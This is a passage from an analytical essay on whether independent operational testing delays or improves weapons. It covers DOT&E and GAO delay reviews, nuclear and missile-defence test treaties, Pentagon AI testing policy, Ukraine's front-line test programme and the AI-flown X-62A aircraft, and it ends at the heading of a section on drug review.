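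## Did independent weapons testing delay weapons or improve them?

Frontier labs don't publish the dates that would show whether faster tests lead to earlier releases. There is better evidence from the US military, which has had an independent testing office since 1983. The office has traced what went wrong with more than a hundred delayed weapons, and Congress's auditors have investigated the complaint that the office itself delays weapons.

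### What the testing office can block

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) after a series of scandals. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for it. According to Senator Warren's office (2022), officials had exposed rigged tests and falsified reports. In a later letter to the Pentagon, Senator Warren's office (2026) also mentioned the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

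In developmental testing, engineers check a weapon's design as they build it. In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary troops try the weapon in realistic combat conditions. A weapon can do well in one and badly in the other. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018) describes Spider, a networked landmine system. Its developmental tests concentrated on technical requirements, and soldiers could not operate or maintain it in operational tests. Spider went into full production seven years late.

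The army, navy and air force still run the operational tests themselves. DOT&E approves the test plans, watches the tests, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the weapon works. By law, a major weapon can't go into full-rate production until the service has finished initial operational testing and DOT&E has reported on the results.

But the law requires only that the weapon be tested, not that it pass. The official who makes the production decision can approve the weapon even after reading a report that it is ineffective. This is a much weaker requirement than the one Amodei proposes for AI models.

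DOT&E's real power is over the quality of the test. *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, shows how DOT&E used that power with the P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft. The Navy had postponed the aircraft's wide-area submarine search, one of the main reasons for buying it, to a second version. DOT&E found the Navy's test plan for that version inadequate and refused to submit its report on the first version until it had approved a better plan. The two sides agreed on a plan, and full-rate production went ahead on schedule.

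Troops can also get a weapon before the full-rate decision. The services buy early batches under low-rate production, partly for testing, and they can release a weapon early to meet urgent needs. The Army sent out 66 Spider systems in 2009, more than three years before Spider passed its operational tests.

### The Bradley and the Sergeant York

In the 1980s an Air Force colonel, James Burton, insisted on testing how the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry, would stand up to enemy fire. *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that the results were disastrous and forced the Army to improve the vehicle's armour and fire protection, which saved American lives. POGO campaigns for strict weapons testing and doesn't estimate how many lives were saved, but it seems very likely that better fire protection saved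 some.

The Bradley case is better evidence for realistic testing than for DOT&E. POGO was answering Thomas Donnelly of the American Enterprise Institute, who had argued that DOT&E does harm and used the Bradley as an example. POGO pointed out that other offices had found the Bradley's problems, some of them years before DOT&E existed.

The Pentagon could not fix the Sergeant York at a price it was willing to pay. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in 1985, after further tests. A cancellation like this is hard to count as either a delay or an improvement. The Army never got the gun, but it avoided spending years buying and maintaining one that didn't work.

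### Reviews of delayed weapons

By 2011, people who ran weapons programmes were complaining that testers added needless requirements, cost and time. The Pentagon's head of acquisition ordered an assessment, which was based on interviews with senior officials and found no significant evidence that testers typically did this. DOT&E also reviewed delayed programmes itself and extended that review several times.

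An early version of DOT&E's review, *Reasons Behind Program Delays*, lists 41 programmes. In six of them, part of the delay came from trouble running the tests, such as a lack of targets or a busy test range. Later that year DOT&E's director, Gilmore, extended the review to 67 programmes with long delays or large cost overruns (*Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*). Tests had found faults in the weapon in 56 of these programmes, and eight had trouble running the tests.

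The largest such study, DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), covers 115 programmes that were at least six months late and had a full-rate decision after 2000. DOT&E chose them from the 320 it was then overseeing, leaving out a few whose details were secret. It compared each programme's old and new schedules and recorded every cause of delay it could find. Faults found in tests contributed to 87 of the delays, funding or management problems to 72, manufacturing or software problems to 61, and trouble running the tests to 26. The numbers add up to more than 115 because most programmes had several problems.

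The appendix to another DOT&E update, from 2017, covers 39 Army programmes. Tests found faults in 31 of them, and four had trouble running the tests.

| Review | Programmes | Faults found in tests | Trouble running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | 67 | 56 (84%) | 8 (12%) |
| 2014 | 115 | 87 (76%) | 26 (23%) |
| 2017, Army only | 39 | 31 (79%) | 4 (10%) |

DOT&E did all of this work itself, and it had an obvious interest in showing that testing was not to blame. Sorting the causes also involved some judgement. In 2011 Gilmore named one programme that testing alone had delayed, an Army battlefield communications system whose test unit had been deployed. In 2014 DOT&E listed a second cause for the same programme and concluded that trouble running a test had never been the only cause of a delay.

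The reviews also have no comparison group. Tests also find faults in programmes that finish on time, so the 76% doesn't show how much more likely a programme is to be late when its tests find faults. DOT&E doesn't divide the delay among its causes either. If a programme ran four years late because of a funding dispute and a three-month wait for a target, DOT&E counts each cause once.

Even so, the basic result is probably right. The gap between 87 and 26 is large, and the assessment ordered by the head of acquisition, whose side had made the complaint, reached a similar conclusion. Operational testing also adds little to a programme's cost. Gilmore found that it added an average of 0.65% across 78 programmes, or $65 million on a $10 billion weapon.

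Better test sites could therefore have helped with about a quarter of the delays in the 2014 review, though each of those programmes had other problems too. The Navy had the most to gain, because it had trouble running tests in 16 of its 43 programmes, compared with 10 of 72 elsewhere. Often the Navy had no ship or target available.

For example, only one American test range had the electronic equipment needed to test the Miniature Air Launched Decoy, which aircraft release to confuse enemy air defences. Many other users wanted the range, and results took more than two months to arrive because there were too few qualified staff. These problems contributed to a delay of over three years in the decoy's operational testing. But the tests uncovered two kinds of failure that DOT&E thought would otherwise have first appeared on the first day of combat. A second range would have let the military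 find these faults and field the decoy sooner.

### Why a fault found in a test still delays a weapon

Gilmore concluded that the results of testing usually cause the delays, "not the testing itself". This is a good answer to the charge that testers waste time, but the delays still depend on the tests as well as the faults. If nobody finds a weapon's fault, the service fields the weapon on time with the fault still in it.

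Suppose a new radio is ready for production in January 2028 but has a fault that takes 18 months to repair. A three-month operational test finds the fault, and troops get a working radio in October 2029. Without the test, they get the faulty radio in January 2028. They take a year to work out what is wrong, engineers take 18 months to repair the design, and refitting the radios already in use takes another six months. The troops then have a working radio in January 2031. The test has delayed the radio by 21 months but brought forward a working one by 15. (These figures are illustrative.)

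Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how bad the fault is and what the troops use in the meantime. Troops with an old radio that works can wait, but if they have nothing, even a faulty radio may be better. A test that finds no fault adds three months and provides only reassurance.

Operational tests often find faults. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* covers 75 operational tests in the 2015 financial year. In 48 of them, the weapon had problems serious enough to count against it in DOT&E's evaluation, and in 29 the tests revealed serious problems that nobody had known about. These are again the office's own judgements, but the details are often concrete. On one helicopter, restarting the missile-defence system to clear a fault could leave the crew at risk for an extended time. The manual gave the time for each step, but the danger of the total delay in combat became clear only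 in a realistic test.

Most of the problems in those tests were known before testing began, and in many cases the programme had planned to deal with them later. Programmes could therefore avoid some of the delays that follow operational tests by repairing known faults sooner, without weakening the tests. GAO made a related recommendation in December 2025, urging the Pentagon to involve testers from the start and to test in repeated rounds during development.

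The delays reported in DOT&E's reviews also overstate how long troops waited for weapons. Many are delays to the full-rate production decision, and a service can keep buying a weapon without that decision. The MQ-9 Reaper drone's full-rate decision came more than seven years late, but DOT&E notes that this did not affect deliveries.

The Patriot PAC-3, an air-defence system, is a more worrying case. Operational tests in 2002 showed that it did not meet all of its main requirements, so the Pentagon put off the decision on full-rate production, which was at least 17 years late by the time of the 2017 update. The Army kept buying missiles anyway, and the system was used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot units performed well there against simple Iraqi missiles but shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen. It isn't clear that the shortfalls found in 2002 led to these deaths.

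### What Congress's auditors found

GAO had less of a stake in the answer than DOT&E. For its 2015 review, it asked armed services officials which of the 454 programmes DOT&E oversaw between 2010 and 2014 had significant disputes with the office over operational testing. They named 42, about 9%. GAO then studied ten of the most serious cases in depth.

It found that DOT&E had raised valid concerns in all ten, and that most of the disputes had only limited effects on cost or schedule. Over the same period, DOT&E approved 620 test plans and rejected 14. Service officials still complained that approval could take a long time and that DOT&E's senior staff sometimes rejected a plan that its junior staff had accepted.

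Three of the ten disputes were expensive or threatened a long delay:

- DOT&E wanted the Navy to test the defences of a new version of its DDG-51 destroyer on an unmanned ship, since firing realistic missiles at a ship with a crew would be too dangerous. The estimated extra cost was $320–470 million, of which the Navy might recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment.
- DOT&E wanted the Navy to set off explosives in the water near the *Gerald R. Ford*, a new aircraft carrier, before its first deployment. The test could have delayed deployment by one to six months. Waiting for the next carrier would have put off the discovery of any weaknesses by five to seven years. The Navy held the trial in 2021, before the ship first deployed.
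- DOT&E found that test ranges lacked the equipment to imitate the latest air defences, which the F-35 fighter would have to face. The Pentagon provided about $491 million to fix this.

Delaying the carrier by a few months is worthwhile to find out whether a ship meant to serve for decades can survive a nearby explosion, unless the Navy urgently needs it at sea.

GAO's method could have missed some delays because GAO counted disputes. A programme that added six months of tests at DOT&E's request without objecting would not appear. But the officials who named the disputes were the ones with complaints about DOT&E, so they had every reason to mention the worst cases.

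Some effects may also have come later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* reports a 2026 GAO finding that the new destroyer would be ready for operations about three years later than originally scheduled because of changes to its operational test plans. Those changes may have had nothing to do with the 2015 dispute, however.

GAO also described why managers of weapons programmes might want fewer tests. They have to meet cost and schedule targets, and tests can reveal problems that put the whole programme in doubt, so postponing a difficult test can spare them unwelcome attention. An AI company whose rival is about to release a model is in much the same position, although the pressure on a weapons programme comes mainly from its budget.

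### The F-35 and its missing simulator

The F-35's managers agreed that the aircraft should face up-to-date threats in its tests, but did not want to pay for the equipment. Their reluctance was understandable, because other aircraft would use the equipment too, but if every programme reasons this way, nobody builds it. The money eventually came from outside the F-35's budget.

A shortage of test facilities had already contributed to the F-35's delays. DOT&E's 2011 briefing lists insufficient laboratories for testing software among the reasons for restructuring the programme in 2010, along with late test aircraft and unrealistic plans.

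The longest wait was for a simulator. No outdoor range could reproduce enough modern air defences and enemy aircraft at once, so the operational test plan included simulated missions flown by real pilots. Operational testing began in December 2018, and the Pentagon had hoped to decide on full-rate production about a year later. But the simulator was not ready, and pilots did not finish the simulated missions until September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

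By then, Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35s, all officially from low-rate production. The missing simulator delayed the formal decision by more than four years but did little to slow deliveries. Pilots flew the F-35, and allies bought it, before anyone had finished testing it against the hardest threats.

With an earlier simulator, the Pentagon would have learned about any weaknesses while there were fewer aircraft to fix. It probably would not have received many more aircraft, because production was already running and the military was not waiting for the results. So in this case, better testing infrastructure would have mostly improved safety and effectiveness, with little effect on speed.

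### Production before the tests end

The Air Force has done something similar with the T-7, a jet for training pilots. It decided to begin production in April 2026, but most of the developmental testing will not finish until April 2028, and some lower-priority work will continue until May 2029, according to Breaking Defense. The results of operational testing will presumably come even later.

The tests took longer partly because the Air Force lacked the maintenance staff and spare parts to keep enough test jets flying. Engineers also needed more time for analysis and software. More mechanics and parts would probably have shortened the tests without making them less thorough.

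Starting production early saves time if the remaining tests go well. If they reveal a serious fault, the Air Force has to repair the jets it has already bought as well as the design. Suppose it takes delivery of 30 jets before the tests end, and there is a one-in-three chance of a fault that costs $3 million per jet to repair. The expected cost is $30 million, which might be a reasonable price for two extra years of training in modern aircraft. It would be a poor bargain if the fault could kill a student pilot. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

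A tight schedule can also lead a programme to drop tests. The Air Force had cut the planned test flights of a new hypersonic missile from seven to five, and officials told GAO the schedule still had "effectively zero margin". They expected that one serious failure would probably keep them from finishing all five in time.

### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support. By January 2026 the office had grown back to 45 posts, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

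Hegseth gave two main reasons. He expected to save $300 million a year, and wrote that redundant and non-essential work at the office was affecting the military's ability to field the best systems rapidly. In November 2025 he stated the trade-off in a speech quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The idea is that troops are in more danger without new weapons than with imperfect ones. That can be true, especially in wartime, but it depends on how imperfect the weapons are, which operational tests measure.

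*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the cuts were triggered at least in part by DOT&E's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile-defence project. The Pentagon's official explanation doesn't mention this reason.

GAO examined the effects in the first half of 2026. It found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor's work managing the data had stopped. The office lost nearly all its senior civilian posts. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which presumably helped them tell a service that its test plan was inadequate.

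DOT&E oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 financial year and 173 in 2025. The cuts don't explain the whole fall, because some programmes had finished testing or been merged or cancelled. DOT&E dropped others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. These included the Army's new rifle, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, although failures of an earlier Army rifle had helped lead to the office's creation.

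The Pentagon has a separate route for weapons that it wants to develop or field within five years, and testing oversight is most limited there. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 projects on this route, and its staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests that the law would otherwise require. If they do, the route will have weakened operational testing as a check on fielding, even though the testing rules stayed the same.

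Nobody has measured the effect of the cuts on weapons. GAO warned that troops are more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case. There is no sign that the cuts have sped up fielding either. In its 2026 assessment, GAO put the average time to deliver a major weapon at over 12 years, longer than the year before. This is very weak evidence against the cuts, since most of those delays began long before May 2025. But if DOT&E's own reviews are right, the cuts will save little time unless the services also stop looking for faults or stop repairing them.

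Congress has resisted the cuts. Its defence act for the 2026 financial year requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. Lawmakers also asked the Pentagon for a report on their effects, but it had not submitted one by May 2026.

The effects may also become harder for outsiders to see. At the end of July 2026, the Pentagon removed DOT&E's annual reports from the office's public website. Readers now need a military access card, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is reasonable, but the law requires an unclassified version, and Congress and the public use the same reports to check whether the services have repaired their weapons. POGO has posted copies of the old reports,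 but the ones most likely to show the effects of the cuts have not come out yet.

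## Do test ranges speed up arms races?

If armed forces won't rely on untested weapons, governments should be able to slow an arms race by agreeing not to test. Governments have tried this in four treaties since 1963, three on nuclear weapons and one on missile defences.

| Treaty | Tests it banned | Tests it still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | underground explosions |
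| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers | fixed, land-based defences at agreed ranges |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | smaller underground tests |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | all nuclear explosions | simulations and experiments with no nuclear explosion |

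### What the treaties slowed

The 1963 treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the superpowers continued testing underground. The United States conducted roughly two-thirds of its 1,054 nuclear tests after signing it. President Kennedy had promised a vigorous underground programme to win the Senate's approval. The treaty did end some research, such as high-altitude explosions to study the effects on missiles and radars. France and China never signed it. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

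The 1974 limit was about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It took effect only in March 1976, and the United States set off several larger explosions in the months before. After that, designers kept their tests within the limit. The W88, a submarine missile warhead that went into production in 1988, has an estimated yield of about 475 kilotons, more than three times the largest test the treaty allowed, so its designers had to rely on smaller tests and calculations.

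The clearest evidence of delay comes from the missile-defence treaty. In the late 1980s, Congress refused to fund tests of space-based defences that would break the traditional reading of the treaty. In October 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld postponed several tests because they might have violated the treaty, including one in which a ship's radar would have tracked a long-range missile. The United States left the treaty in June 2002 and installed its first interceptors in Alaska two years later. But the treaty also limited deployment directly, and hitting a missile in flight was very difficult, so the test limits don't explain all of the delay. They also didn't stop the race in offensive weapons, as both sides added thousands of warheads in the decade after signing the treaty.

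The 1996 treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. The major nuclear powers stopped testing anyway. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea tested openly. Its first explosion, in 2006, probably yielded less than one kiloton, and its sixth, in 2017, probably yielded more than 100. Tests therefore seem to matter a great deal for a newcomer. But China, which stopped in 1996 after 45 tests, has since built many more warheads without openly testing again.

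So test limits probably slow a country most when testing is its only way to learn what it needs to know. They do little to stop a country from building more of a weapon it already knows will work.

### Replacing nuclear tests with laboratories

The United States last carried out a nuclear explosive test in September 1992. It set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to keep its warheads usable. Each year, scientists take some warheads apart and look for signs of ageing. They measure how aged plutonium and explosives behave, and put the results into computer models that they have checked against records of past nuclear tests.

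The programme also needed new laboratories. At Los Alamos, powerful X-ray machines photograph mock warheads as they implode. Since 1997, scientists in tunnels under the Nevada desert have used explosives to compress plutonium in amounts too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. A giant laser in California recreates some of the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion. Every year the laboratory directors advise the president on whether the country needs to resume testing, and for decades they have said it does not.

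This work made a ban politically possible. When President Clinton backed a complete ban in 1995, he made his support conditional on the programme. The Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because many senators doubted that computers and laboratories could replace test explosions.

The same work made the ban a weaker restraint. In 2019 the United States produced a low-yield version of an existing submarine warhead without an explosive test. India had complained during the treaty negotiations that countries with advanced laboratories could keep improving their weapons. The complaint was largely justified, since a country with 1,000 old tests to check its models against can learn far more from a simulation than a country with six.

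The ban still constrained new designs somewhat, because the models are most reliable for designs close to those that scientists have already exploded, so a radically new warhead would be risky. Without a substitute for testing, the United States might have been more restrained for a while, but it would probably have refused to stop testing in the first place.

A similar ban would be much harder to apply to military AI. Over 300 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world listen for nuclear explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces, but targeting software can be tested inside an ordinary data centre. Simulation is also often the main test for software, rather than a substitute for live testing.

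### The argument that better tests put AI in the field sooner

In October 2020, Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, published a report with Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Gabrielle Chefitz, Flournoy's colleague at the consulting firm WestExec Advisors. They argued that better testing would let the Pentagon use machine learning sooner.

Their reasoning starts from the weaknesses of the existing tests. A machine-learning system can do well in familiar conditions and fail when they change slightly, and an enemy can feed it bad data. CSET's *Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz*, the Georgetown research centre's account of the report's launch, records Flournoy's view that the Pentagon's established testing system did not suit AI. Without convincing tests, troops have no good reason to trust a system, and a system they don't trust is useless. Tests designed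 for machine learning would give troops that reason and keep up with the software. According to CSET's *Building Trust Through Testing*, the authors therefore expected a robust testing system to increase trust and so speed up deployment.

They proposed a team drawn from across the Pentagon that would report to the deputy secretary's office, do research on testing and assess particular models. They also wanted Congress to make it easier to buy testing tools from private companies. CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively* recounts that at the launch, Jane Pinelis, who ran testing at the Pentagon's AI centre, described a fear inside the department that testing could become a "bottleneck". Flournoy shared the concern and warned that the country could lose its technical advantage if it didn't balance thorough testing with speed.

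Tests could make deployment both faster and safer. Suppose the Pentagon has ten AI systems, six of which work. Without good tests, commanders guess and field five, of which three work and two are dangerous because they don't. With good tests, they field all six that work and none of the others. But a rival now faces six working systems instead of three, and has more reason to hurry its own. So although the report's argument is convincing about a single army, a safer arsenal for one side can still speed up the race between the two sides.

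Evidence from the Air Force's work on AI pilots gives the argument some support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* cites a finding that expert test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. The memo recommends early tests of how people and AI work together, and calls benchmarking "the infrastructure that can make rapid acquisition more reliable".

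Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think weak evaluations can reduce safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argued in April 2025 that AI developers had borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from safety engineering without keeping their usual meaning. A system can then pass a so-called safety evaluation without meeting the standards the military applies to other dangerous equipment, and reach troops faster as a result.

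They argue that the missing piece is a decision about how safe is safe enough. They contrast AI with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Elected representatives and regulators could argue about a number like that, and engineers could test against it. AI developers have largely chosen their own limits, using competition with China to justify more risk.

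Flournoy and her colleagues also wanted high standards, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the Pentagon will get good tests. If the Pentagon trusts tests that don't measure the failures that matter in combat, it will deploy unreliable systems sooner.

### Speed as the aim of the Pentagon's 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). It tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It also requires them to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and makes this ability a main criterion for choosing which models to buy.

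The strategy treats testing as both an obstacle and a tool. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, alongside others such as slow contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "we are blowing up these barriers".

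Yet the strategy also funds a good deal of testing. One of its seven leading projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulation and feed the results back to developers and troops. Another, Swarm Forge, brings together elite units and technology companies to try new ways of fighting with AI. Officials must report monthly on how quickly the projects deploy AI, but the public memorandum requires no similar measure of errors or accidents.

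The Pentagon's drone test sites have much the same purpose. In July 2025 Hegseth ordered the services to designate three national ranges for training with drones. The Drone Dominance Program held its first contest at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026. Military operators fly drones from competing companies there, and the Pentagon orders from the best performers. It planned to order about 30,000 drones after the first round and receive them within months. A contest like this prevents orders for drones that perform badly and speeds up the purchase of the winners.

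The Pentagon is deploying AI models faster and with less testing. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (August 2026), Kane and Chaudhry reported that it had increased the number of AI companies approved for its most secret networks from one to eight without expanding its ability to evaluate their models to match. It relied largely on tests provided by the vendors. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team, but the deadlines for both had passed and neither existed. The operational testing office, whose staff Hegseth had cut, had not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

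The consequences are hard to measure. In tests with an Army corps in 2024, the targeting system Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Two years later, during the war with Iran, the military used Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether its accuracy had improved by then. A mistaken identification doesn't always lead to a strike, because people are supposed to check it, but at that pace they have little time to do so.

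Kane and Chaudhry also doubt that removing barriers has made the military much faster. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating the seven projects. Approving software as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and in a mid-2026 survey no Pentagon decision-maker reported finishing in under six months. If the approval takes a year, cutting a month of capability tests to a week saves at most about 6% of that time.

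They therefore want models that change often to normally receive provisional security approval, followed by continuous monitoring, while a separate test of what the model can do remains compulsory. This seems sensible because it would shorten the longest wait without weakening the test most likely to catch a model that misidentifies targets. They also agree with Flournoy that trusted tests would speed adoption. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) had similarly argued that faster fielding requires faster test results.

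### Testing foreign weapons in Ukraine

Ukraine lets foreign arms companies test weapons on an active front line, which no ordinary range can offer. Brave1, a defence technology organisation backed by the Ukrainian government, launched its Test in Ukraine programme in July 2025. In *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine*, Desmarais (2025) reported that the programme would accept drones, electronic warfare systems and AI products from allied countries, and that Brave1 would match companies with Ukrainian manufacturers for "co-production and faster deployment".

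A company applies online and, according to The Defense Post, must supply its prices and technical specifications. If it gets a permit, it can run its own tests or leave them to Brave1. A company that leaves them to Brave1 can send its product, train Ukrainian troops online and wait for their report, according to FBC News' *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025). Brave1 also helps with imports, data protection and handling equipment damaged or destroyed in the tests.

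Many of the tests take place at training grounds rather than in combat. The programme's first company, the German manufacturer Diehl, tested an unmanned ground vehicle at a training ground of Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*. Soldiers who had used such vehicles then recommended changes.

The programme has grown quickly. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones* reported 45 applications soon after the launch, and quoted Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, saying that companies did not have to wait months for permits. Kohanets's *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next-Generation Drone Warfare* reported that hundreds of companies had applied and dozens were testing by May 2026. These figures come from the organisation that runs the programme, and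 they don't show how many companies finished their tests or sold anything.

There also seems to be no published figure for the time from a test to a purchase, though speed is an aim. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 held large trials of drones that use AI to home in on moving ground targets. The ministry said it needed such tests partly to buy the most effective systems as quickly as possible (Центр журналистских расследований, *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением*, 2026). Airbus (2026) announced in July that it would bring its technologies into Test in Ukraine "to accelerate deployment".

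The best example of testing saving time is Occam Industries, a British start-up that makes AI software for drones. It arrived in Ukraine with European-made systems that did well in early tests but proved poorly suited to the front. Brave1 introduced it to Ukrainian manufacturers, and its software now runs on Ukrainian drones intended for combat. Without the tests, Occam might have spent months improving the wrong product, or sent it to soldiers who couldn't use it.

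But a fast test range does little for a company that is slow to change its designs. Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, Oleksii Vyskub, said that Ukrainian manufacturers often update their drones every three months, while many Western firms change a design only after a long review. He could name just one Western company ready to work at the Ukrainian pace. *Build with Ukraine* (2026), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, also attributes Ukraine's advantage to quick adaptation and combat testing rather than superior technology.

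Short cycles matter because the enemy adapts too. Suppose each new drone works for four months before the enemy learns to jam it. A company that needs a year per version has a working drone a third of the time, while one that needs three months always has one. If the enemy then learns to jam each version after two months, even the fast company has a working drone only two-thirds of the time. Both sides are now working much harder, and the drones are less useful than they were before the enemy sped up. The war causes most of this pressure, but a range that helps one side adapt gives the other a reason to adapt faster.

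Ukraine is also opening its tests and data to more partners. New rules for joint weapons projects, whose first grants total over €100 million, require every project to go through Test in Ukraine (*Украина запускает новые правила для разработки оружия с партнерами*). Up to 12 British companies will be able to train AI on five million frames of combat footage (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). The data stays on a protected Ukrainian platform, but the companies' improved models can presumably be useful in other wars. A programme that began as a way to help Ukraine defend itself may therefore speed up drone development in many other countries.

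### The X-62A and faster software changes

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that AI can fly it. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme, which aimed to develop trustworthy AI for air combat. The programme's test problem was the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. Developers first trained the AI in simulation. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), they went from simulated F-16s to a real one in less than three years.

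The aircraft made 12 test flights with AI in the first half of December 2022. Engineers could switch from one AI program to another in minutes. They could also correct a program using data from a flight and fly the new version within hours, the Air Force Research Laboratory reported. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, estimated that the upgraded aircraft had brought full-scale flight tests of AI forward by at least a year. The estimate is rough, because he ran the programme and had no other to compare it with.

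The AI fought its first dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that this was less than a year after the team first installed AI on the aircraft it flew. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The number of lines changed is a crude measure of progress, since one line can matter more than 1,000 others, but engineers would normally be very reluctant to change so much of the software that keeps an aircraft in the air.

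The X-62A has a separate safety system and carries pilots who can switch the AI off. An official on one of the AI teams told the laboratory that the safety system was key to faster testing. With it, engineers could try new software without first proving that it would never make a dangerous mistake. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. This may seem to conflict with the finding that pilots often took over too early, but that finding may come from other trials in the same programme.

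Safety equipment therefore made development faster without obviously making the flights more dangerous. The same may not be true when the military fields the software. A combat drone has no pilot on board to take over, so the Air Force will need better evidence that the AI is safe on its own. If commanders rely on the X-62A's good record for this, they will credit the AI with some of the safety that the pilots and the backup system provided.

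Testing has continued to move quickly. In a later series, an AI program used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft 27 times over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. At the same time, engineers installed another company's AI and tried stricter limits on what an AI pilot could do. The Air Force finished both pieces of work in about three months. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center is now funding new radar and other sensors for the aircraft, which will let it try more complex missions. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing*, the aircraft can also support weapons programmes directly. If it does, some of the time saved in research could bring AI-controlled aircraft into service sooner.

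### Could rivals share their tests?

Testing could also slow a race if rivals used it to reassure each other. A country that suspects its rival of fielding unreliable AI may put its own forces on higher alert or rush out an untested system. If both countries used the same tests and each could see that the other's systems had passed, they would have less reason to fear an accidental attack.

Access to a rival's nuclear test site once made arms control easier. In 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The exercise helped the two governments agree on how to check compliance with the 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, which entered into force in 1990.

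AI is harder to check in this way. The scientists in 1988 needed to measure only the size of an explosion. To judge whether a targeting system is reliable, inspectors would have to know a great deal about how it works, including weaknesses that their country could exploit in a war. And if engineers can change an AI pilot and fly it again within hours, the version in use a week later might not be the one they inspected, so a certificate would offer limited reassurance.

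Good results can frighten a rival too. Suppose a test shows that a country's drones identify the right target 99% of the time. Its rival can worry less about accidents, but now knows that the drones would be very effective against its own troops.

No rival powers are publicly known to have agreed on shared tests for military AI. The closest thing is a political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries have endorsed. It calls for rigorous testing of military AI, but it sets no common tests, requires no inspections and is not legally binding. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

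Rivals might find it easier to start with failures that neither side wants, such as an air-defence system mistaking an airliner for a missile. They could agree on how to test for that mistake without showing each other their software or their results. Each country would benefit if the other's system were safer, even though a good shared test might also help the other field it sooner.

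## Did faster drug review cost safety?

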